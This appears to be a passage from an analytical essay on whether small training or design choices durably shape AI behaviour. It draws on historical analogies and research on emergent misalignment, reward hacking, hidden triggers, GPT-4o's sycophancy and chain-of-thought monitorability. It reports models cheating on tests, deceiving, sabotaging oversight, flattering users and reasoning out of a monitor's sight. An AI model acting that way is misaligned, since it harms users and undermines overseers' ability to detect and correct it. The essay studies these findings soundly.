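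In Winner's account, Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Buses were about twelve feet tall and couldn't pass underneath. This made it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended more on buses, to reach Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. Caro's evidence that Moses intended this came largely from one of Moses's former aides.

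The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that higher bridges would not have let the buses through, because the authorities already banned buses and other commercial vehicles from the parkways. Other roads led to the beach. Joerges also doubted that Moses's parkways differed much from those of other planners of the period, who designed them for private cars.

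The ban seriously weakens the story, because raising every bridge by three feet would have changed nothing on the day the roads opened. But a legislature can repeal a ban quickly, while rebuilding dozens of bridges takes years and a great deal of money. Whether the bridges changed anything therefore depends on whether a later government would have lifted the ban if buses had fit under them, and Joerges's objection doesn't settle that. Similarly, a rule in an AI system's behaviour document that merely repeats the law would make no difference until the law changed, but then it might matter a good deal.

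Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a small technical change. A few engineers could have made the bridges higher at modest cost, and few drivers would have noticed. Its effects were also the least far-reaching. The low bridges mattered to the people they kept from the beach, but this effect would have weakened as more families bought cars, and the government of New York stayed much the same.

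### Why the larger claims have weaker evidence

The best documented small choices seem to be the less consequential ones. Historians know which railway gauge Stephenson's rivals proposed and can read what Densmore thought of the new typewriter keyboard in 1872. They have no comparable records for the stirrup, and the adoption of the plough was hardly a decision.

This is partly because large effects have longer chains of causes. A new railway simply copied the gauge of the line it joined, whereas the stirrup could have led to feudalism only through changes in tactics, the make-up of armies, the cost of horses and the law of land, each of which had other causes too. There are also fewer cases to compare. Many regions chose a railway gauge separately, but the Frankish kingdom reorganised itself only once, and even 165 countries amount to far fewer independent cases if neighbours resemble each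 other.

We would therefore expect this pattern if no small choice had ever transformed a society, and equally if some occasionally had, because such effects would be the hardest to trace. The shortage of well-documented large cases is a good reason to distrust anyone who cites the stirrup as proof, but only weak evidence that small choices never transform societies.

The comparison is also difficult because the older case has had more time to show long-run effects but has poorer records. If Martel did make a fateful decision about stirrups, it has had nearly 1,300 years to affect the world, but he left no explanation of it. Densmore's letters survive, but QWERTY has had only about 150 years to have an effect.

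## How far small changes in training alter an AI system's behaviour

Researchers can train the same AI model repeatedly, changing one thing each time, so they can test how a small change affects a system's behaviour more directly than any historical case allows. So far, some tiny changes have transformed a model's behaviour and others have had no effect, and it is often hard to predict which effect a change will have.

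### When early training decides the result

The training of an AI model can be path-dependent, much as the choice of a railway gauge was. The more path-dependent it is, the more the finished model depends on small details of how training went.

A model with only one adjustable number, *x*, can show when a small change matters. Training moves *x* downhill on a curve that measures the model's error. If the error is (*x* − 1)², the curve has one lowest point, and *x* ends up at 1 wherever it starts. If the error is (*x*² − 1)², there are two equally good lowest points, at 1 and −1. If each step moves *x* downhill by a tenth of the slope, then *x* passes 0.99 after 17 steps when it starts at 0.01, and passes −0.99 after 17 steps when it starts at −0.01. This difference of 0.02 at the start decides which lowest point *x* reaches, but a change of 0.02 after those 17 steps has no lasting effect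 because training returns *x* to the same lowest point.

Real models have billions of such numbers, so nobody can look at the curve. If path dependence is high, a few well-chosen examples early in training could establish a trait that survives the rest of training, and a test halfway through would reveal a good deal about the finished model. But two companies that trained their systems in roughly the same way could end up with very different ones. If path dependence is low, the order of events in training would hardly matter. The companies' systems would be more alike, and an early trait could vanish once the model learned a better way to do the same job. A developer could still change the model by changing what training rewards, which moves the lowest point of the curve.

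### A hundred runs of the same training

Training involves some randomness, including the order of the training examples. A program generates this randomness from a starting number called the seed, so researchers can change the seed and keep everything else the same.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small final component that gives the answer. On new sentences similar to those in the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

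The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to detect reliance on shared words alone. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On swaps like this one, the worst copy was never right and the best was right 66.2 per cent of the time, while guessing would have scored 50 per cent. McCoy and colleagues think the training data allowed many equally good solutions, and chance decided which one each copy learned. A developer who trained one copy and tested it only on familiar sentences would not have known how well it handled these swaps.

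*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) reports earlier findings that example order and starting values contribute about equally to the variation, and that models which differ only in their fine-tuning seed disagree on about 8 per cent of examples in the same sentence task. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that started from identical weights and differed only in the order of their data. In two of the set-ups, most of the five runs did well on three unfamiliar tests, but one or two did much worse on all three. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens.

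These models were small by current standards, and the experiments measured skills, which may vary more or less than dispositions do. The copies of BERT were also reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of sentence that McCoy and colleagues tested. Still, the seed mattered most in unfamiliar situations, and a coup would be unfamiliar to an AI system.

Such variation makes it harder to change a model on purpose. Suppose the rate of some behaviour varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a new sentence in the behaviour document lowers it by 2 points on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, a developer would need to train about 98 models with the sentence and 98 without it. A developer who trained only one of each could easily conclude that the sentence had raised the rate.

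### A flipped sign

In one experiment in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people read four continuations of a passage and chose the most positive and happy one. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices, and trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the text close to what the original model would have written.

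If this training worked perfectly, the probability of each continuation would be proportional to

ρ × e^(*r*/β),

where ρ is its probability under the original model, *r* is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful continuation with a reward of 1 or a gloomy one with a reward of −1, and β is 0.5. After training, the model would write the cheerful one about 98 per cent of the time. Put a minus sign in front of *r*, and it would write the gloomy one 98 per cent of the time instead.

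An error in OpenAI's code flipped the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The penalty for unnatural text kept working, so the model still wrote fluent English. The researchers had told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained, so they discovered the problem only when training had finished.

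OpenAI's sign error was about as small as a technical change can be, yet it reversed the model's behaviour. The effect was so obvious that the error lasted for only one training run. An error in the reward model itself might be harder to spot. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. The reward model's preferences then reversed in seven other areas, and more completely than when the researchers gave the same data to the underlying language model. A developer who used this reward model's scores without checking them would repeat OpenAI's mistake, but would find no wrong sign in the code.

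### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant that answers requests for Python code with code containing security flaws, and doesn't mention them. The examples were all about programming, but when asked about unrelated subjects the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who reproduced the result at OpenAI, report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the dataset had 6,000 examples.

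Betley and colleagues (2025) also ran comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested in order to learn. A sentence or two about why the user wanted the code therefore seemed to determine whether the model became hostile to people in general.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that training was drawing on something the model already contained.

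To look for it, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. One feature, named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the normal GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and turning it down in the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad code makes the malicious characters more active, because they would write such code, and the model takes on their other traits as well.

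Anthropic's worry about the rule on professional help is also that a narrow lesson could change how a model behaves in general. The insecure-code result makes that worry more credible, although 6,000 examples of hidden sabotage are a much stronger lesson than one overcautious rule.

### Permission to cheat

Anthropic published a more practical case in November 2025, in a study of reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score by cheating, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also began to behave badly in other ways. When the training instructions said cheating was allowed, the models still cheated, but they misbehaved much less in other ways. Presumably this is because cheating no longer broke a rule, so rewarding it didn't train the models to act like rule-breakers in general.

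This is the best example so far of a small technical change that alters a model's behaviour. One line of instructions, chosen for that purpose, changed what the model learned from the cheating. Researchers call the method inoculation prompting. Anthropic has also used it to train its commercial models, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the insecure-code experiment by a team that includes several of the original researchers.

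The follow-up also found that the method can hide bad behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on three kinds of bad data, with an instruction that made the behaviour acceptable. The models gave good answers to ordinary test questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite of the instruction. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the models trained on text they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic does.

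The educational comparison was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the educational examples and then asked it questions with similar wording, it was significantly misaligned. The sentence about education had confined the bad behaviour to situations that the original tests didn't include.

### Changes that made little difference

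Researchers have also made small changes that had hardly any effect on a model's behaviour, so these results don't show that it is sensitive to every small change.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights is as training goes on. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on risky financial advice. In some schedules the adjustments shrank smoothly, and in others they rose and fell in cycles. If path dependence were high, one of the schedules might have produced a model that learned the bad advice without becoming bad in general, but none did. Models that had learned the advice about equally well were about equally misaligned, and the small differences between them shrank as the researchers asked more questions. This looks like the curve with one lowest point,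 at least for one model and one dataset.

Causing misalignment can also take a lot of bad data. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the mix of good and bad. Mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice. With insecure code it took three-quarters, or 4,500 examples, which a developer would hardly overlook. A model they trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but didn't show the broad malice of the other models.

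The misalignment also seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1 per cent of its answers were then misaligned. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice had nothing to do with programming.

Ordinary tests may again have missed some misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained hints of programming. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of the two kinds of data, 20 per cent of it insecure code. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but when they asked it to write its answers as a Python string, 22.3 per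 cent were misaligned.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt the quick repairs. The researchers fine-tuned one model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid cure disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They concluded that the evidence for emergent misalignment is "less robust than previously claimed".

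Their result weakens the explanation based on characters, because a malicious character has no obvious connection to the length of an answer. Small changes can still matter, though. The length of the training answers is a detail that a developer might settle in an afternoon, and here it determined whether the model seemed permanently cured.

The original effect may also depend on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with publicly available weights on each of 13 datasets. After training on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00 on the eight questions researchers have used most often since Betley's experiment. A wider set of 3,202 test items did show some change, including more discrimination. A researcher starting with these models and the usual eight questions might never have discovered emergent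 misalignment.

### Whether models settle into a few characters

If every large model learns from much the same human writing, that writing may limit how far a developer can shape a model's behaviour. MacAskill and Davidson suggest in a footnote that pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, might already steer AI systems towards a small number of character types. They offer no evidence for this, but research on emergent misalignment provides some.

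Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four downloadable models before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features related to safety and to being an assistant became less active. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. A model that goes wrong may therefore be imitating villains from novels and films.

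Pretraining also seems to affect how a model scores on individual questions after bad fine-tuning. For each test question, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's score after bad fine-tuning with the score of its pretraining-only version. The average correlation was about 0.3, which means the earlier score accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation between questions. They could predict between 20 and 50 per cent from the model's internal activity when it read the question before the bad fine-tuning began, which still leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

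Other researchers, cited by Rao and colleagues, argue that fine-tuning is elastic, meaning that models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour with further training. This tendency is stronger for larger models trained on more data. If they are right, a trait added late in training would fade unless the developer kept reinforcing it.

It is less clear that models from different developers converge. The comparison by Domingues and colleagues covers four companies: Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and Google. The researchers measured how much of the available room for bad behaviour each model used up. If a model deceives people in 60 per cent of test cases before fine-tuning and 80 per cent afterwards, it has used half of the remaining 40 points and scores 0.5. These are the averages over eight kinds of bad behaviour and 13 datasets:

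| Model | Company | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Mistral | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Google | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 0.001 |

The same 13 datasets had a large effect on one model and almost none on another. Neither model size nor the company explains the pattern, since Alibaba's three models range from 0.001 to 0.236. Part of Mistral's high score may reflect lost ability, because fine-tuning also made that model worse at ordinary tasks. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B may also have a technical cause, because the researchers used a method that trains only a small set of extra weights, and it left an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers untouched. They also trained each combination only once,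 so it is impossible to tell from the table how much the random seed affected the scores.

Deception increased in all eight models, and it was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. But models that looked equally bad overall were often bad in different ways. Among pairs with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar in GPT-4o, where versions trained on insecure code talked more about wanting control, while versions trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. The idea that models fall into a few character types is probably too simple, even for models that behave badly.

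All of this concerns how models go wrong and may not apply to their ordinary characters. MacAskill and Davidson say that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which are made by four rival companies, differ meaningfully. Those differences show that developers have some freedom to shape a model's character, at least in everyday conversation.

If there were only a few character types, developers would have fewer characters to choose from, so many small changes would make no difference. But a small change that did move a model from one type to another would have a large effect, as changing the starting value did on the curve with two lowest points.

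### Whether a trained character holds in new situations

Some AI safety researchers object that a model trained to be honest or restrained may still act differently in situations unlike its training. They expect this problem to grow as systems become more capable and can do things that nobody could have included in the training examples. If they are right, it is premature to debate whether the general's AI system should refuse to help with a coup, because writing the rule down wouldn't determine what the system does.

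The experiments support a good part of this objection. McCoy's hundred copies behaved alike until they were given an unusual sentence. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user wrote "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", so a tester would have had to think of mentioning fish to find the problem.

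Even without hidden triggers, a short test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a developer asks eight questions 100 times each and gets no bad answers. If the answers are independent, the test rules out only bad-answer rates above about 0.37 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A rate just below that would produce more than 350,000 bad answers in 100 million similar conversations.

Character training could still be useful despite this objection. The insecure-code models went wrong because training generalised far beyond its examples, and good training might generalise in the same way. MacAskill and Davidson report hearing from researchers that good character training has made models behave better in new situations, which is encouraging but second-hand. Their argument requires only some predictable connection between the character a developer aims for and the one that results. The good health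 advice that repaired GPT-4o is modest evidence of such a connection, since it changed answers unrelated to health.

### How close the experiments come to a single sentence

Most of these changes were bigger than an edit to a behaviour document. Another AI model can easily produce six thousand examples of insecure code, but nobody at an AI company would regard training on them as a minor change. The flipped sign, the permission to cheat, the mention of education and the length of the answers are much closer to a small edit. Each of these details took little effort to change but had a large effect on what the model did, at least in some circumstances. None of the experiments compared models that differed only by one sentence in a behaviour document, where thousands of other sentences would also influence the same behaviour.

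The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they usually tested the model soon after the change. A commercial model goes through much more training, and its successor goes through still more. Training on the 120 examples removed nearly all visible effects of the insecure code, which suggests that later training could often undo such a change unintentionally. Hidden triggers might last longer because nobody would know to train against them, but a test with 10,000 examples is short compared with the life of a product.

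Few of the altered models were used by the public. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an exception, and it had the unwanted effect of making the model flatter its users. In the laboratory, the largest measured effect of a small change was on a model's answers to a few thousand test questions. An experiment on that scale can't detect a change in how people vote, what they think is right or who governs them.

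## Whether competition and users would undo a small change

Once a changed model is on sale, customers can switch to a rival's, and those who stay can tell it to behave differently. MacAskill and Davidson treat this as the main objection to their own argument. If buyers and users determine how AI systems behave, a developer's small change might affect one product for a few months and have no other effect.

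### The objection

AI companies compete for profit and public approval, and their governments compete for military power. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this competition could push companies to make their models as helpful as possible, to drop refusals for military customers and perhaps to let the models flatter people. Competition could also lead companies to sell models that each customer can adjust, which would produce many AI characters, chosen by the customers.

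Users can also override a model's character. Someone set on seizing power can ignore its objections, change its standing instructions or fine-tune it. If a task has a correct answer that anyone can check, character hardly matters, because the model either gives that answer or doesn't. People might keep control even if they saw only a tiny fraction of what AI systems did, much as the chief executive of a large company does today. In MacAskill and Davidson's example, an AI company divides its computing power between safety research and work on more capable models. An AI adviser might influence the split slightly, but they concede that market forces and the leadership's priorities would matter far more.

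Some AI safety researchers think competition has an effect even earlier, because it determines how companies train their models. They expect a model's behaviour to come mostly from training on commercially useful tasks, and very little from a document describing how it should behave.

User overrides would weaken some changes much more than others. In the earlier voting example, an assistant's habit switched 100,000 votes. If a tenth of its users had turned the habit off, it would still have switched about 90,000. A refusal to help the general plan a coup, however, would fail completely if that one person got round it, and he has a strong reason to try.

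He could also try another supplier. Suppose three other companies sell models that could do the job, and each model independently has an even chance of refusing him. The first company's refusal then stops him only if all three others also refuse, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 1 in 8. If the three companies copy each other's rules so closely that their models always act alike, the probability rises to 1 in 2. Switching suppliers would also take time and might let more people learn of the plot.

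### How much room the pressures leave

MacAskill and Davidson reply that the pressures are real but leave room for AI systems to differ. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market. The public cares intensely about a few things AI systems do, such as producing child sexual abuse material, but hardly at all about what they say on the foundations of ethics. People also ask for help before they know exactly what they want, so they will accept many kinds of answer.

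In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says that an assistant presented with an ethical dilemma could say the matter depends on personal values, decline to advise, set out the arguments other people have made, or work through the problem with the user. He thinks the choice makes little commercial difference but might affect what people end up believing. He has no sales figures, but he notes that current assistants often give all of these answers, depending on the question, so all of them are evidently commercially viable.

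Competition may also be too slow to remove a slightly unprofitable trait. If a product grows 5 per cent a year more slowly than its rival, it takes about 14 years to halve in size relative to that rival, and MacAskill and Davidson expect the most important decisions to come much sooner. However, a company can change its product as soon as people complain, before they leave, as OpenAI did twice in 2025.

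MacAskill and Davidson add that a single company might be far ahead at the crucial time and face little competition. It would then have more freedom from its customers, but probably less from its government. They predict that powerful people will make demands about AI behaviour once AI is capable enough. The US government, for instance, would not want an AI system that would under any circumstances try to overthrow it.

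Some changes cost a company almost nothing. Users might be mildly annoyed when an assistant encourages reflection, but not enough to switch to another. MacAskill and Davidson also think situations such as constitutional crises are too rare for market pressure to shape how a model behaves in them.

This is convincing for ordinary customers but less so for armies, which buy most of their equipment for situations they hope will never arise and will want to know in advance whether a system will follow orders. MacAskill mentioned reports of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over military and national security work that Claude was unwilling to do, and he accepts that developers have much less influence here. Still, pressure from buyers might help preserve a rule against assisting coups, because a general can hardly ask a supplier for a system that would help him stage one, and a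 government that fears its generals has good reason to ask for a system that would refuse.

A change could survive competition because it has no drawbacks, but that alone gives rivals little reason to copy it, and its own developer may delete it in the next revision without much thought.

MacAskill and Davidson answer that early products shape what people expect. The public has no firm view yet of how an AI system should behave. People who grow used to assistants with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helps with wrongdoing, while people who think of AI as a tool might resent one that refuses. Companies would build what their customers expected, and legislators might write those expectations into law. Users' habits would then help keep the early design in place, as typists' training did for QWERTY. MacAskill points out that people already accept refusals, because AI assistants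 have always refused some requests.

MacAskill and Davidson cite past changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition to show that opinion is malleable. These examples also partly weaken their argument, because if people could change their minds about DDT after it was in wide use, they could change their minds about AI systems too.

### An update that lasted four days

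OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

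OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

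OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update", so this was a small technical change by the test used here. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and decided to trust the trial. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and the model's behaviour got worse even though that rule hadn't changed. This gives some support to the researchers who think a behaviour document matters less than the rest of training.

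Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, thought it plausible that nobody would correct this kind of fault, because people enjoy hearing that their ideas are brilliant. The trial results are consistent with this, but the withdrawal isn't. Although pressure from users helped to produce the flattery, feedback from a much larger group then helped to remove it.

The correction was quick partly because the flattery was so obvious. MacAskill worries that companies will remove only the worst excesses, and that models will keep reinforcing people's political biases in less noticeable ways. A milder version of the same update might have stayed in place for months. Milder cases are also less likely to become public, so the known reversals probably make correction look more reliable than it is.

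A flattering AI adviser could do more damage in government than in ordinary conversation. In one scenario in Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a head of state asks her AI chief of staff to plan the seizure of part of an allied country. One version of the AI calls the plan brave and starts work, and the other tells her it has serious problems. If an AI flattered only very powerful people, it might draw too few complaints for anyone to act on.

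A rival could easily have made OpenAI's mistake, because every company that sells a chat assistant has a reason to train it on what users like. MacAskill thinks Google's Gemini flatters users more than any other current assistant, and Wiblin stopped using it for that reason. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that flattery doesn't depend on one decision at OpenAI, and that companies can differ in how much their models flatter users and still stay in business.

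### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 8 August to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and that all paying users had it again by 12 August. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the reversal to lost customers.

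Some users had built their work around the old model, while others felt they had lost something personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with their anxiety and depression. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

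MacAskill read many of the complaints and concluded that GPT-4o had behaved like a friend and that many of its users were lonely, rather than missing flattery. OpenAI also said that users had preferred the model's warmth and conversational style, and that some needed more time to move their creative work. A friend doesn't have to flatter, so if MacAskill is right, OpenAI could have kept the friendliness people valued while removing the flattery that did harm.

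The two episodes suggest that a change is harder to reverse once people have lived with it. OpenAI withdrew the April update after only four days, whereas GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. But the episodes differ in more than duration, because many people found the April update unpleasant, which was not true of the older model's warmth.

Despite this attachment, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after its return. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it each day. Altman had also told Platformer that few people had intense relationships with individual models. But the usage figure may understate the attachment, since GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. As the second retirement approached, some users tried to make their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,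 *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Software developers could still pay to use the original, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

GPT-4o's manner has continued to influence ChatGPT since the model was removed. OpenAI says the complaints directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This supports MacAskill and Davidson's claim that early products shape what people expect from later ones. It also fits the objection, because each user now partly controls a trait that the developer originally chose.

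Another company would probably have faced similar protests. On 2 August 2025, before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, even though Anthropic had given two months' notice before shutting it off. A company that was losing subscribers would probably have given in, as OpenAI did. It is much less certain that a rival would have given its most popular model the same warmth. If ChatGPT had been brisk and formal in 2024, its users might have demanded in August 2025 that OpenAI restore that style.

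### Leaving written reasoning alone

Users notice a model's warmth immediately, but they rarely see how a company scores the model in training. One scoring choice concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In July 2025, researchers from several rival companies and other organisations argued that developers should take care to keep this reasoning informative.

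*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the reasoning a model writes out is informative now. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. For a long problem, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. These models are usually trained by a program that rewards the final answer and ignores the reasoning, so they are under little pressure to make the reasoning look respectable. Models that cheat often write that they are about to, and an automated monitor can read this and alert somebody.

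A developer might want to score the reasoning too, perhaps to shorten it or remove offensive language. Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning could then become a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Leaving that score out of training is a decision not to make a small technical change. This decision costs little, and few customers would know about it.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, to publish the results, and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They don't propose an absolute rule, because training on the reasoning might make a model much safer, which could justify some loss of monitorability. They also think public pressure could undo the practice. If companies showed the reasoning to users, they might feel obliged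 to make it look safe to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity. The paper therefore makes no recommendation on whether to show it.

OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning in training, but in an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, it disclosed that it had accidentally scored some of the reasoning while training models it later released. It fixed the error and found no clear evidence of harm to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written by an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. So a company can fail to follow this practice even when it wants to keep it and has no commercial reason to drop it.

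### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In its safety overview, OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core research goal and said it took the trend seriously. It also said that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. That comparison is reassuring about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't restore the monitor's ability to catch a later model that behaves worse.

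Astra reportedly used a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that new designs might reduce the need for written reasoning. It isn't clear that the looped design caused the decline in Astra. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI had not confirmed reports that it deliberately limited visibility to improve the model's abilities.

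If a design of this kind did cause a decline, competition could undo the effect of a small change without anyone reversing the change itself. Rivals would have a strong reason to copy a more efficient design, because it affects performance directly. A company could keep its promise never to score the reasoning, but the promise would have less effect each year as the model did more of its thinking outside that reasoning.

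Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" and feared that confused reporting would start one.

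A precedent matters only if rivals would otherwise have acted differently or later. Korbak and colleagues cite designs for internal reasoning that researchers published in 2024 and 2025, so other companies didn't need OpenAI to give them the idea. But a successful product might persuade them that it was worth the expense. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all put their names to the paper that defended the decision not to score reasoning, so some of those companies would probably have adopted the practice without OpenAI.

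A simple game with invented payoffs shows what the precedent depends on. Two companies each choose between a readable design and an opaque but more efficient one. If both stay readable, each gets 10, because they have fewer accidents. If both switch, each gets 6. If only one switches, the other gets 3.

Suppose a company that switches alone gets 12. Each company then does better by switching, whatever the other does, so a company that held back would only lose money. Suppose instead that a company that switches alone gets 8. Neither then has a reason to switch first, but if one does, the other gains by following, and after that neither gains by switching back alone. One company's decision could therefore settle which design both use. Nobody knows which version is closer to the real industry.

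Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report their results. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations. These measures would make a switch easier to see but don't forbid it.

In the first version of the game, a penalty of 2.5 for using the opaque design would be enough to keep both companies on the readable design if they started there, since a company that switched alone would get 9.5 instead of 10. If both had already switched, the penalty would have to be more than 3 to bring them back, because at 2.5 each would still get 3.5 by staying opaque and only 3 by going back alone.

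## Whether later AI systems would preserve, correct or magnify a small change

Even if buyers and rivals leave a small change alone for five years, it still has to last for hundreds more to affect the long run. Companies replace their AI models quickly, and GPT-4o's successors kept only some of its manner. Whether a small change could still matter in a thousand years depends on whether later AI systems, and the people who control them, preserve, correct or magnify it.

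### The arithmetic of lasting a thousand years

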